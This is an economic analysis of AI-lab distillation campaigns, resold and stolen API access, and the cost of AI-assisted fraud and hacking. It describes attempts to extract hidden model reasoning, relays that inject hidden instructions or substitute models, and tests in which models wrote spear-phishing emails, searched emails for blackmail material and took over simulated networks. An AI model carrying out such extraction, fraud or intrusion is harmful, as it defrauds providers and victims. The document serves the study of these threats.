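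OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to make its models reveal hidden reasoning. OpenAI first noticed them on 1 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then traced similar prompts to a cluster of over 15,000 users and shut it down by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved was working together.

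Sixteen thousand requests are too few to explain a new model's general ability. They look more like a test of a technique, or the start of a campaign that OpenAI interrupted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) adds that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic gives more detail about its attributions, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the records behind them.

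The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy.

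### What the queries would cost

None of these sources gives the number of tokens in an average exchange, so any estimate of the cost of querying has to assume one. The table uses $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which are typical list prices for Anthropic's Opus models. The short exchange might be a question with some background and a worked answer. The long one might be a step in a programming task that requires the model to read several files first.

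| | Short exchange | Long exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens (assumed) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Output tokens (assumed) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Price of one exchange | $0.035 | $0.20 |
| 16 million exchanges (February, three firms) | $0.56 million | $3.2 million |
| 151 million exchanges (September, Alibaba) | $5.3 million | $30 million |
| 190 million exchanges (September, five firms) | $6.7 million | $38 million |

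The true figure could lie outside this range. A long programming session might send 100,000 input tokens with each request, which raises the price of an exchange to $0.60 and Alibaba's bill to $91 million. But much of that input repeats from one request to the next, and providers often charge less for repeated text. If 90,000 of the 100,000 tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the price of an exchange falls back to just under $0.20.

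The firms may also have paid well below list price. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the firms saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Some of the accounts used stolen keys.

Finding a way around a provider's protections adds little to the cost of copying a model. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to learn which would expose Claude's reasoning. That experiment cost between $420 and $2,400 at the table's prices. It belongs in the fixed cost *F* in the formula for expected return, because the developer then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign.

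Training the student on the collected text is also cheap compared with buying the text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. If the student uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, and a chip rented for $3 an hour performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training once on all 151 million exchanges would cost about $0.2 million for short exchanges and $1.7 million for long ones. Even with long exchanges, 1,000 chips could finish in just over three weeks.

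Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. The student model's original training does require them, as does reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate many attempts at each task. Training on saved replies depends on them much less, and a chip shortage that prevents a firm from building a leading model from scratch would hardly slow it.

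### Comparing the bill with other costs

Alibaba's bill of $5.3 million to $30 million is between 7 and 39 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The bill for all three firms in February is at most 4 per cent of that cost. Leading models have become more expensive to train since GPT-4, so the percentages are probably lower for today's models.

A copier still has to pay for most of what an independent developer needs. A team of 300 engineers at an illustrative $300,000 each costs $90 million a year. If distillation saves that team four months, the copier saves $30 million in pay, enough to cover even the larger estimate of Alibaba's bill. Two weeks would save only about $3.5 million, and the campaign would lose money unless reaching the market earlier is worth more than the pay. An analyst therefore most needs to know how much time distillation saves, but nobody outside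 these companies knows.

The price of alternatives sets an upper limit on what the replies are worth. If three in ten replies survive checking, each usable example from distillation costs between 12 and 67 cents. A specialist paid $50 to write one would cost at least 75 times as much. But a developer can also generate examples with an open-weight model or its own model for little more than the price of running it. The closed model's replies are then worth only their improvement over those examples, which will be small for routine questions and larger for difficult programming tasks.

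Claims about the victims' losses are harder to interpret. According to Music Business Worldwide, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. Neither figure measures what the copiers gained. In the table, the September queries for all five firms come to no more than $38 million, and the provider received that money where the accounts were paying customers. A loss in the billions would have to come from sales that American companies later lose to cheaper rivals. Estimating those sales requires knowing how much worse the rival models would have been without distillation.

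### Problems with the advisory's dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so most of that period came after both releases.

| Date | American models on the advisory's list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
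| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March and April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Updated V3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (experimental) |

Eight of the 12 listed models came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train it or the original V3. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI model's name. If the first means GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, DeepSeek could have used three of the listed models in time.

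The agencies may have had the later updates in mind. That would explain why the list includes Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the updated R1. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the advisory's mid-2025 limit, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's models to build R1. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available early enough. But the advisory can't support the stronger claim that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini and Grok to build R1, whose launch alarmed investors that month.

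The advisory's remark about DeepSeek's costs has a similar weakness. It calls the company's published figure of $5.6 million misleading for leaving out the data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's V3 report did say that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. But adding all three firms' February bill for distillation queries would raise it only to between $6.2 million and $8.8 million, still far below the cost of GPT-4. If the comparison between the two models is unfair, the main reason is probably that the figure omits research, staff and equipment.

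The dates also complicate the case against Moonshot. The agencies say it extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Thirty-seven days is long enough for a late round of training but not for building the model. Anthropic does not confirm the claim in its September report, where it says the campaigns it attributed to specific developers targeted its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. OpenAI's busiest days, 24 and 25 July, came after K3's release.

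The lists also seem to mix different kinds of use. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot could use it without evading any restrictions. MiniMax's includes writing internal software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A list of every American model a firm has used is much weaker evidence than a list of models whose outputs it trained on.

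### Is distillation the core of these firms' work?

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale does show that the firms wanted the data. A company that spends millions and keeps replacing banned accounts presumably expects a return, and Alibaba shifted quickly to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first. But the number of exchanges measures only effort, and even $30 million would be a modest part of a large developer's annual budget. The firms also had to design and train the models that learned from the replies.

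Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, that the firms' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Its own count for DeepSeek makes even that hard to judge. The 150,000 exchanges it had found by then are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. They could have improved a few skills but hardly have produced most of a model's abilities. The 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 could supply about 1.2 million examples even if nine in ten were useless, but they came too late to explain anything DeepSeek released in 2025.

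Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in an April memo that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The match may be only apparent, because imitation tends to do best on familiar kinds of task. That would fit the finding that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models. But developers could produce the same pattern by tuning their models to well-known tests, without distilling another model, so the gap alone can't show which happened. Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not rest on engineering alone.

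The accused firms have said little in public. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, while Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, thought it too soon to judge whether the Chinese firm had copied his company's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included text from other companies' models. Its answer applies only to the first version of R1 and is consistent with the table of dates. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the September report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

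China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusation "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai. The state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic's allegations are meant to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The technique is common, as Tian says, but that doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and forbidden access. SenseTime also has a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic later accused it too.

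Research on distillation partly supports the view that it contributes less than the agencies claim. Gudibande and colleagues found that the starting model mattered more than the amount of imitation. DeepSeek's R1 paper was much more positive about distillation, but still concluded that going beyond the current limits might require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these firms collected were enough to significantly improve programming, reasoning and tool use. All three findings can be true if distillation speeds up the last stage of training and contributes much less to earlier stages.

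On this evidence, distillation probably saved several of these firms months of work on particular skills, but calling it the core of Chinese development is too strong. The best test would be to train two copies of the same starting model, one with Claude's or GPT's replies and one without, and compare them on private tests. Only the developers have the data to do this with the models in question. Outsiders can instead track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If American companies' 2026 defences work and distillation is the core of Chinese development, that lag should grow well beyond four to eight months. The effect may take a release or two to show, because the firms can keep training on replies they have already saved. A change in China's chip supply over the same period would also make the result hard to interpret.

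## Stolen keys and resold access

Some of the firms accused of distillation reached Claude and GPT through resellers, unauthorised services that forward customers' requests to a model through accounts the resellers control. Resellers also serve many ordinary users. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, and researchers call them relays or shadow APIs.

Resellers need a steady supply of accounts, and thieves provide some of them. LLMjacking is the use of stolen keys or accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes how the practice grew from the first reports in May 2024 into a commercial market by early 2026. Theft and resale overlap, but a thief may keep a stolen key for personal use, and a reseller may use only free trials or shared subscriptions.

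### Where the access comes from

| Source of access | Who bears the cost | What the operator spends |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen key | The key's owner, usually at list price | The price of the key, or the work of finding and testing one |
| Stolen card, or a charge disputed after use | The provider or a bank, or the cardholder if nobody notices | The price of the card details |
| Free trials and start-up credits | The provider or cloud company that supplies the computing | A phone number, an email address and perhaps a false identity for each account |
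| Shared subscription | The provider, if customers use more than the fee covers | The monthly fee |
| Unprotected server or chatbot | Its owner | Searching the internet for one |

Stolen keys and logins often come from malware that copies them from people's computers. Kirk (2026), who works for the login security company Okta, describes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* a collection of such data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The collection covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and held thousands of unexpired logins for technology and AI services, but only dozens of working API keys, roughly one for every hundred machines. A saved login can be as useful as a key because it lets the thief into the account without a password or second check.

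Other thieves look for keys in published code and badly protected files. Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers connected accidentally exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. A developer's account is worth more to a thief than a single key, because whoever controls it can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

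Attackers also look for AI servers left open to the internet. The security company Pillar set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) linked part of this activity to a chain of three parties. One scanned the internet for open servers, another tested what each server could do, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning.

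The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so they don't show how much the attackers stole elsewhere. Not all of them were connected with resale. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

Resellers who use free credits don't have to steal from a customer, but they need many accounts. Kirk describes a reseller that collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to sell access to Claude. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. If, for illustration, each user consumed $200 of tokens a month at list price, the reseller would need about 1,800 new accounts every month. Start-up credits can be as large as $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic, so one successful application can replace thousands of small ones. The provider loses less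 than a credit's face value because it pays only for the computing.

Subscriptions offer cheap tokens for a different reason. Providers charge a flat monthly fee, and a heavy user can consume far more than the fee would buy through the API. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that his two $100 subscriptions had given him $2,180 of use at API prices in 30 days. At that rate, a dollar's worth of API use costs about 9 cents. A reseller can split such a subscription among several customers.

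Providers have added identity checks to stop people opening accounts in bulk, and suppliers charge to get past them. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. In an earlier black market for Worldcoin accounts, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. The people who supply their faces could later lose much more than that if someone uses the same images to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

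### From the pool to the customer

The operator loads the collected keys and accounts into a free program that distributes customers' requests among them, replaces accounts as the provider closes them, and tracks what each customer owes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services and found that 11 ran on the open-source program One API or versions of it. A company can also use One API legitimately to manage its own keys.

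Operators therefore have low fixed costs and lose little by closing. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared. Other resellers trade quite openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models. Their customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and the resellers forward the requests through accounts registered abroad.

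Account merchants sell to operators, operators sell to customers, and some customers repackage the access and resell it. Qian says that few participants handle more than one or two of these steps. If a provider shuts down one operator's accounts, the account merchants and customers remain, and a replacement operator can start within hours.

Reported discounts vary widely:

- Cohen and Fogel found discounts of 40 to 60 per cent at the marketplace they traced in January 2026.
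- Qian found that Chinese resellers usually charged one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and put typical discounts at 70 to 90 per cent. Kirk gives the same range for the offers he saw, though he measures it against subscription prices.
- Matt Lenhard, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (2026), found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan.

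That last price, 425 yuan for $3,333 of usage, is about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 1.8 cents, a discount of 98 per cent. Lenhard's article instead describes the price as roughly 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which would cost more than paying the provider.

These figures come from different markets and different kinds of supply, so they don't show that prices fell during 2026. They are also asking prices, and a customer may not have received the model named in the listing. Willison (2026), in a summary with the same title, names a Chinese-language forum thread as Lenhard's main source. Lenhard also tracked visits to resellers' websites, and the ten busiest drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month. That suggests a large market but doesn't show how many people paid, since some may visit many times or only compare prices.

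### One reseller's margin

Suppose a reseller charges $40 for tokens with a list price of $100 and spends $3 on servers, payment fees and other running costs. If it buys the tokens from the provider at list price, it loses $63. If it buys a stolen key for $500 and gets $10,000 of tokens from it before the owner cancels the key, each $100 of tokens costs it $5 and it earns $32.

The table compares these two cases with other kinds of supply. The subscription figure comes from Willison's calculation, and the other costs are invented.

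| Supply | Cost of $100 of use | Reseller's profit at a 60% discount | Who makes up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at list price | $100 | −$63 | The reseller |
| Tokens at a 25% volume discount | $75 | −$38 | The reseller |
| Free trials ($1 spent per $5 credit) | $20 | $17 | The provider |
| A cheaper model under a false name | $10 | $27 | The customer |
| Shared subscriptions | $9 | $28 | The provider |
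| Stolen keys | $5 | $32 | The key's owner |

A reseller that offers a 60 per cent discount charges 40 cents per dollar of use. After running costs of 3 cents, it can pay at most 37 cents for supply without losing money. Ordinary volume discounts are unlikely to bring the price that low, so unless the reseller cheats its customers, it needs supply that someone else subsidises, knowingly or not.

A reseller profits from a stolen key only if it works long enough to cover its price. The $500 key has to provide about $1,350 of use before the reseller breaks even, so the reseller loses money if the owner cancels it after $1,000. Subscriptions are less risky in this respect. If the provider closes the accounts after ten days and keeps the fee, the cost of supply triples to about $28 per $100 of use, but the reseller still earns $9 on that $100.

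The deeper discounts are harder to explain. At one yuan, or about 14 cents, per dollar of use, a reseller can pay up to 11 cents for supply, so shared subscriptions would be just about affordable as a source. At Lenhard's 1.8 cents, the reseller wouldn't recover its running costs of 3 cents per dollar of use. A seller at that price must have very low costs, supply something other than what it advertises, or have another source of income.

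Qian describes one such source, the sale of logs. A reseller's machines hold every request and reply, and a log of a programmer's work with Claude may be worth money to a developer that trains models. On each $100 of use sold at a 90 per cent discount, a reseller using shared subscriptions would take in $10 and spend $12, losing $2. That $100 covers 500 of the long exchanges in the earlier estimate of distillation costs, at 20 cents each. If someone bought the logs for 1 cent per exchange (an invented price), the reseller would take in another $5 and make a $3 profit.

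Several Chinese developers have claimed that resellers make their money mainly from the logs, but Qian couldn't verify that operators sell them systematically. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of Qian's article, warns that the article relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. The claim is plausible for resellers charging the lowest prices, but those offering a 60 per cent discount don't need to sell logs to make a profit.

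### What victims have paid

The best-known losses come from companies that sell protection against this kind of theft.

| Source | Amount | How the source arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 2024 | Over $46,000 a day | Calculated potential cost of misusing a Claude 2 model |
| Sysdig, February 2025 | Almost $50,000 in 4.5 days | Usage figures displayed by one reseller's proxy |
| Okta, April 2026 | $25,000 | One software architect's bill |
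| Unit 42, undated case | Nearly $1 million | Charges before the victim contained the attack |

The first figure is now mainly of historical interest. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) repeats it from earlier company research and says that a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, could push the cost above $100,000 a day. Both figures are estimates of what a thief could spend. Sysdig observed more than 85,000 actual requests to Amazon's AI service, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. At 3.5 cents each, the price assumed earlier for a short exchange, those 61,000 requests would have cost about $2,100.

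The second figure has a better basis, but it is probably too high. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that displayed its own usage, 2.2 billion tokens. The proxy's software calculated their cost as $21,868 by treating every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig arrived at $49,596 by averaging the input and output prices, which assumes that half the tokens were output. In long conversations, most tokens are input because the program resends the earlier messages with each request. The true cost at list price was therefore probably between the two estimates and closer to the lower one.

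That proxy also shows how little a reseller may earn compared with the bills key owners receive. The operator charged $30 for 30 days of access. If use continued at the same rate, the key owners' bills would come to between $143,000 and $325,000 a month at list price, and the operator would need between 4,800 and 10,800 subscribers to cover them. The page showed 18 people using the proxy at the time. If one subscriber in 20 was active at any moment, the operator had 360 subscribers and took in $10,800 a month.

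Unit 42's case is evidence of a very large loss, but it can't be used to estimate the average loss, because victims of small thefts seldom call an incident response team. Kirk also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million, which may well be from the same case.

A bill of that size is at least credible. Unit 42 says transfer stations can send tens of millions of requests a day. Ten million short exchanges at 3.5 cents each cost $350,000, so a key connected to a busy service could run up $1 million in three days. Many providers don't limit use by default and bill only periodically, so the owner may notice late unless a spending cap stops the key first. Unit 42 adds that victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

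A reseller would receive $400,000 for a million dollars' worth of stolen use sold at a 60 per cent discount, or about $18,000 at the price Lenhard found. The original thief would receive only part of either sum.

### Why buyers can't check what they get

A reseller's customer sends a request to the reseller's machine, which decrypts it. The reseller can then forward it unchanged, add hidden instructions, or send it to a cheaper model. The reseller also controls the model name and token count returned with the reply. A customer who asks for Claude Opus 5 and receives a fluent answer labelled "Claude Opus 5" therefore has no direct evidence of which model wrote it.

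The most practical way to check whether a reseller is providing the advertised model is to send the same questions to the reseller and the official API and compare the answers. This requires an official account, and many customers use a reseller because they couldn't get one. The comparison may also miss a reseller that substitutes another model for only some requests or starts doing so later.

Two research teams with official accounts have run such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues searched the code that accompanies research papers for resellers, and linked the 17 services to 187 papers. They directly tested only three of the services, chosen for being popular and accessible and for offering many models. Qian writes that Zhang's team audited all 17, but the quality figures cover only these three.

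The team ran a fingerprint test on 24 endpoints, each an address that offers a particular model. The test sends carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 per cent) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. A failed test suggests that an endpoint is serving a different model from the one it offers, but can't prove it, because the method is probabilistic.

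On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through three resellers. A buyer with a 60 per cent discount would pay only 9 per cent less per correct answer than an official customer, and would have many more wrong answers to find. The three resellers scored about the same, which might mean that they shared a supplier or a fault, so they shouldn't count as three independent cases of fraud.

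The 24 endpoints are a small sample because only three operators were behind them. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the other 14 services. Resellers that researchers use may also differ from those that sell mainly to programmers.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested more services in *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026). They bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The team asked factual questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then flagged relays whose accuracy differed from that of the official models. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten.

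The p-value for this difference was 0.07, meaning that if price were unrelated to quality, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The result is suggestive, but it misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a sample of 20 is too small to be conclusive. A high price still doesn't guarantee quality, since two of the more expensive relays also failed to match the official model.

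When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag. Their sample included only relays with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal and asked for a deposit of no more than $15, and the team sent every request from the United States. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the Chinese-language services that offer the deepest discounts.

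The study found a second way to overcharge. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The team could compare charges with account balances at six services, and at one of them the customer paid for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether that relay had added text to the requests or inflated the count.

Even a small number of extra tokens can offset much of a reseller's discount. At a 60 per cent discount, a short exchange officially priced at 3.5 cents costs 1.4 cents. If the reseller adds 4,200 input tokens and charges for them at the discounted rate, the price rises to 2.2 cents and the real discount falls to 36 per cent. With 60,000 extra tokens, the customer pays 13.4 cents, nearly four times the official price.

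Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 replies for tampering and found no confirmed case of added harmful content. Four relays returned instructions to use software tools when the request had forbidden it, but none did so in the second round. These were ordinary, stand-alone requests, so the result doesn't rule out tampering in longer programming sessions, where a reseller would have more to gain. Testing replies also can't reveal whether the reseller kept a copy of the exchange.

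### Ordinary customers and malicious ones

Many of the customers have ordinary reasons for buying. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists, and WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes Chinese academics and engineers who say Claude writes better code than domestic models. Some users of stolen access had similarly modest aims. About 95 per cent of the content that Sysdig recorded in 2024 was role-play, most of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university working on a project about chatbots.

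Ordinary customers break the provider's rules, and some benefit from theft. They may not know it, because a website that sells tokens from stolen keys can look much like a legitimate business. Price matters to most of them, but those in a blocked region may care more about access. That may be one reason relays that charge the official price or more can find customers.

Buying access through a reseller also helps malicious customers hide their identity from the provider, which sees the reseller's account and internet address. Someone who wants help with an attack can hide among thousands of programmers, and Kirk warns that this makes the activity much harder for investigators to trace. In a lawsuit, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen credentials to generate abusive images. A few attackers don't want the model's output. Lenhard describes people who flood a service with requests only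 to run up its owner's bill.

Buyers who want a discount would respond differently to higher prices than buyers who want anonymity. If a crackdown on stolen keys and shared subscriptions forced resellers to charge the full list price, a programmer could switch to an official account where one is available, or to an open-weight model. Someone who wanted anonymity for a fraud worth $10,000 would hardly notice paying $100 for tokens instead of $40. A crackdown would therefore shrink the market mostly by removing its less harmful customers, though those who remained would have less ordinary traffic to hide in.

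## How cheap queries make misuse pay at scale

Buying tokens through a reseller saves a fraudster a little money, but even at list price, tokens cost far less than the human work they can replace. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $200. If each attempt takes $5 of human labour, at least 2.5 per cent must succeed to cover the marginal cost. If a model prepares each attempt for 5 cents, only 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, must succeed.

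The cost of an attempt also determines the smallest sum worth stealing. A fraudster who succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time must take $200 from each victim to break even when an attempt costs $5, but only $2 when it costs 5 cents. People with little money used to be fairly safe because they weren't worth robbing, but cheaper attempts remove much of that safety.

Carlini and colleagues describe how attackers have had to choose between depth and breadth. They could study one valuable victim, such as a bank, and tailor an attack to it, or they could send the same crude attack to millions. Tailoring took too many hours to repeat a million times. A language model can read about each target and write a different attack for each, so attackers might now be able to tailor attacks on a large scale. A few experiments have measured success and cost together, which makes it possible to check whether this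 pays.

### Tailored phishing

A phishing email is meant to get its reader to open a malicious link or hand over a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested both on 101 volunteers from universities. The volunteers had given their institution and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails, but didn't know the researchers would count clicks.

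The researchers split the participants at random into four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, and an email written by human experts got 54 per cent. A tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to research each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email also got 54 per cent. When a person corrected the tool's work, the rate was only slightly higher, at 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the tool's true rate could lie anywhere from roughly 35 to 71 per cent, so the experiment can't show which of the three better methods works best.

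The costs differ much more clearly. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, measured on four targets. The automated version cost 4 cents in model fees and about a cent for the sender address.

Heiding and colleagues had to assume how many clicks lead to a successful fraud and how much each fraud brings in. They borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing and took the proceeds, $136 per fraud, from an industry estimate. The table shows profits calculated from their figures for a sender who earns the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and spends half an hour on each handmade email and a minute on each automated one. The last column also includes the $16,120 they estimate it costs to build the tool.

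| Clicks that lead to payment | Emails that lead to payment | Profit per 1,000 handmade emails | Profit per 1,000 automated emails | Automated emails needed to recover the cost of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.3% | −$2,303 | $298 | 54,123 |
| 2.35% | 1.3% | −$1,013 | $1,578 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% | 4.3% | $3,078 | $5,639 | 2,859 |

This overstates the cost of the handmade emails. The experts wrote a single email, inviting students of any subject to apply for research posts, and sent it to their whole group. Half an hour of work spread over 25 people costs 11 cents each, so the handmade email would have made money at all three conversion rates. Automation has its main advantage when the targets are too varied for one email to interest them all. Heiding and colleagues make the same point about larger audiences, but they still count half an hour of work per recipient when they calculate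 profit.

The tool's fixed cost is also a smaller barrier than it seems, because someone who copies or buys a working tool for a tenth of the price needs only a tenth as many emails to break even. Models newer than those of 2024 may write better emails, but half the recipients already click, so the fraudster has more to gain from improving what happens after the click, which the experiment didn't measure.

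### Obscure software and private files

Finding a flaw in a program with few users has rarely been worth a skilled person's time. To test whether a model changes this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The run cost $270. Claude flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19 of them, three of high severity.

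That is $90 per serious flaw, or at least 9 cents per user of the extension. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack probably didn't pay yet. Companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for a report of the same type of flaw, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people should be worth far less.

The $270 also excludes the cost of checking the reports. The researchers had to examine all 54 themselves, and 35 were wrong. If, for illustration, each check took half an hour of a specialist's time at $60 an hour, checking would cost $1,620, six times the model's fees, and bring the total to $630 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. That holds when failed attempts can be identified at no cost, but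 not when a person has to work out which ones failed.

Smart contracts avoid this problem because a simulator can show whether an attack makes money without anyone reading the model's report. In their scan of new contracts, Xiao and colleagues paid $1,738 in fees per flaw, $109 less than the average flaw brought in. They also report that the most money any model could take from contracts robbed in 2025 rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million over a year, doubling about every 1.3 months. Nearly all of that money came from two contracts, so the trend depends heavily on when models first managed to rob them.

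Carlini and colleagues also had models search private material for things an attacker could sell or use for blackmail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the emails of 150 Enron employees and correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Cheaper models couldn't do this reliably, and running Claude on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars. If finding each blackmail victim cost $3,000 and one in ten paid, the attacker would need $30,000 from each one who did to break even.

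In another test, a model searched a million random images from the web at about 1 cent each and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. It took about 83,000 queries to find each one, so each cost about $830 despite the low price per query.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can take over a whole network by itself. Its main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across them all. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

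A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten. An estimate of *s* for Mythos Preview that was sound in April was therefore only half the May figure, even though both versions had the same name.

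AISI's prices from other cyber tests give a rough idea of what such an attempt costs. Each run in those tests could use up to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If the most expensive run used its full allowance, the price was less than $1.20 per million tokens. At $1.20 per million, an attempt on The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens AISI allows would cost $120. With six successes in ten attempts, each complete takeover would cost $200 on average, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If the price per token were five times as high, a takeover would cost $1,000.

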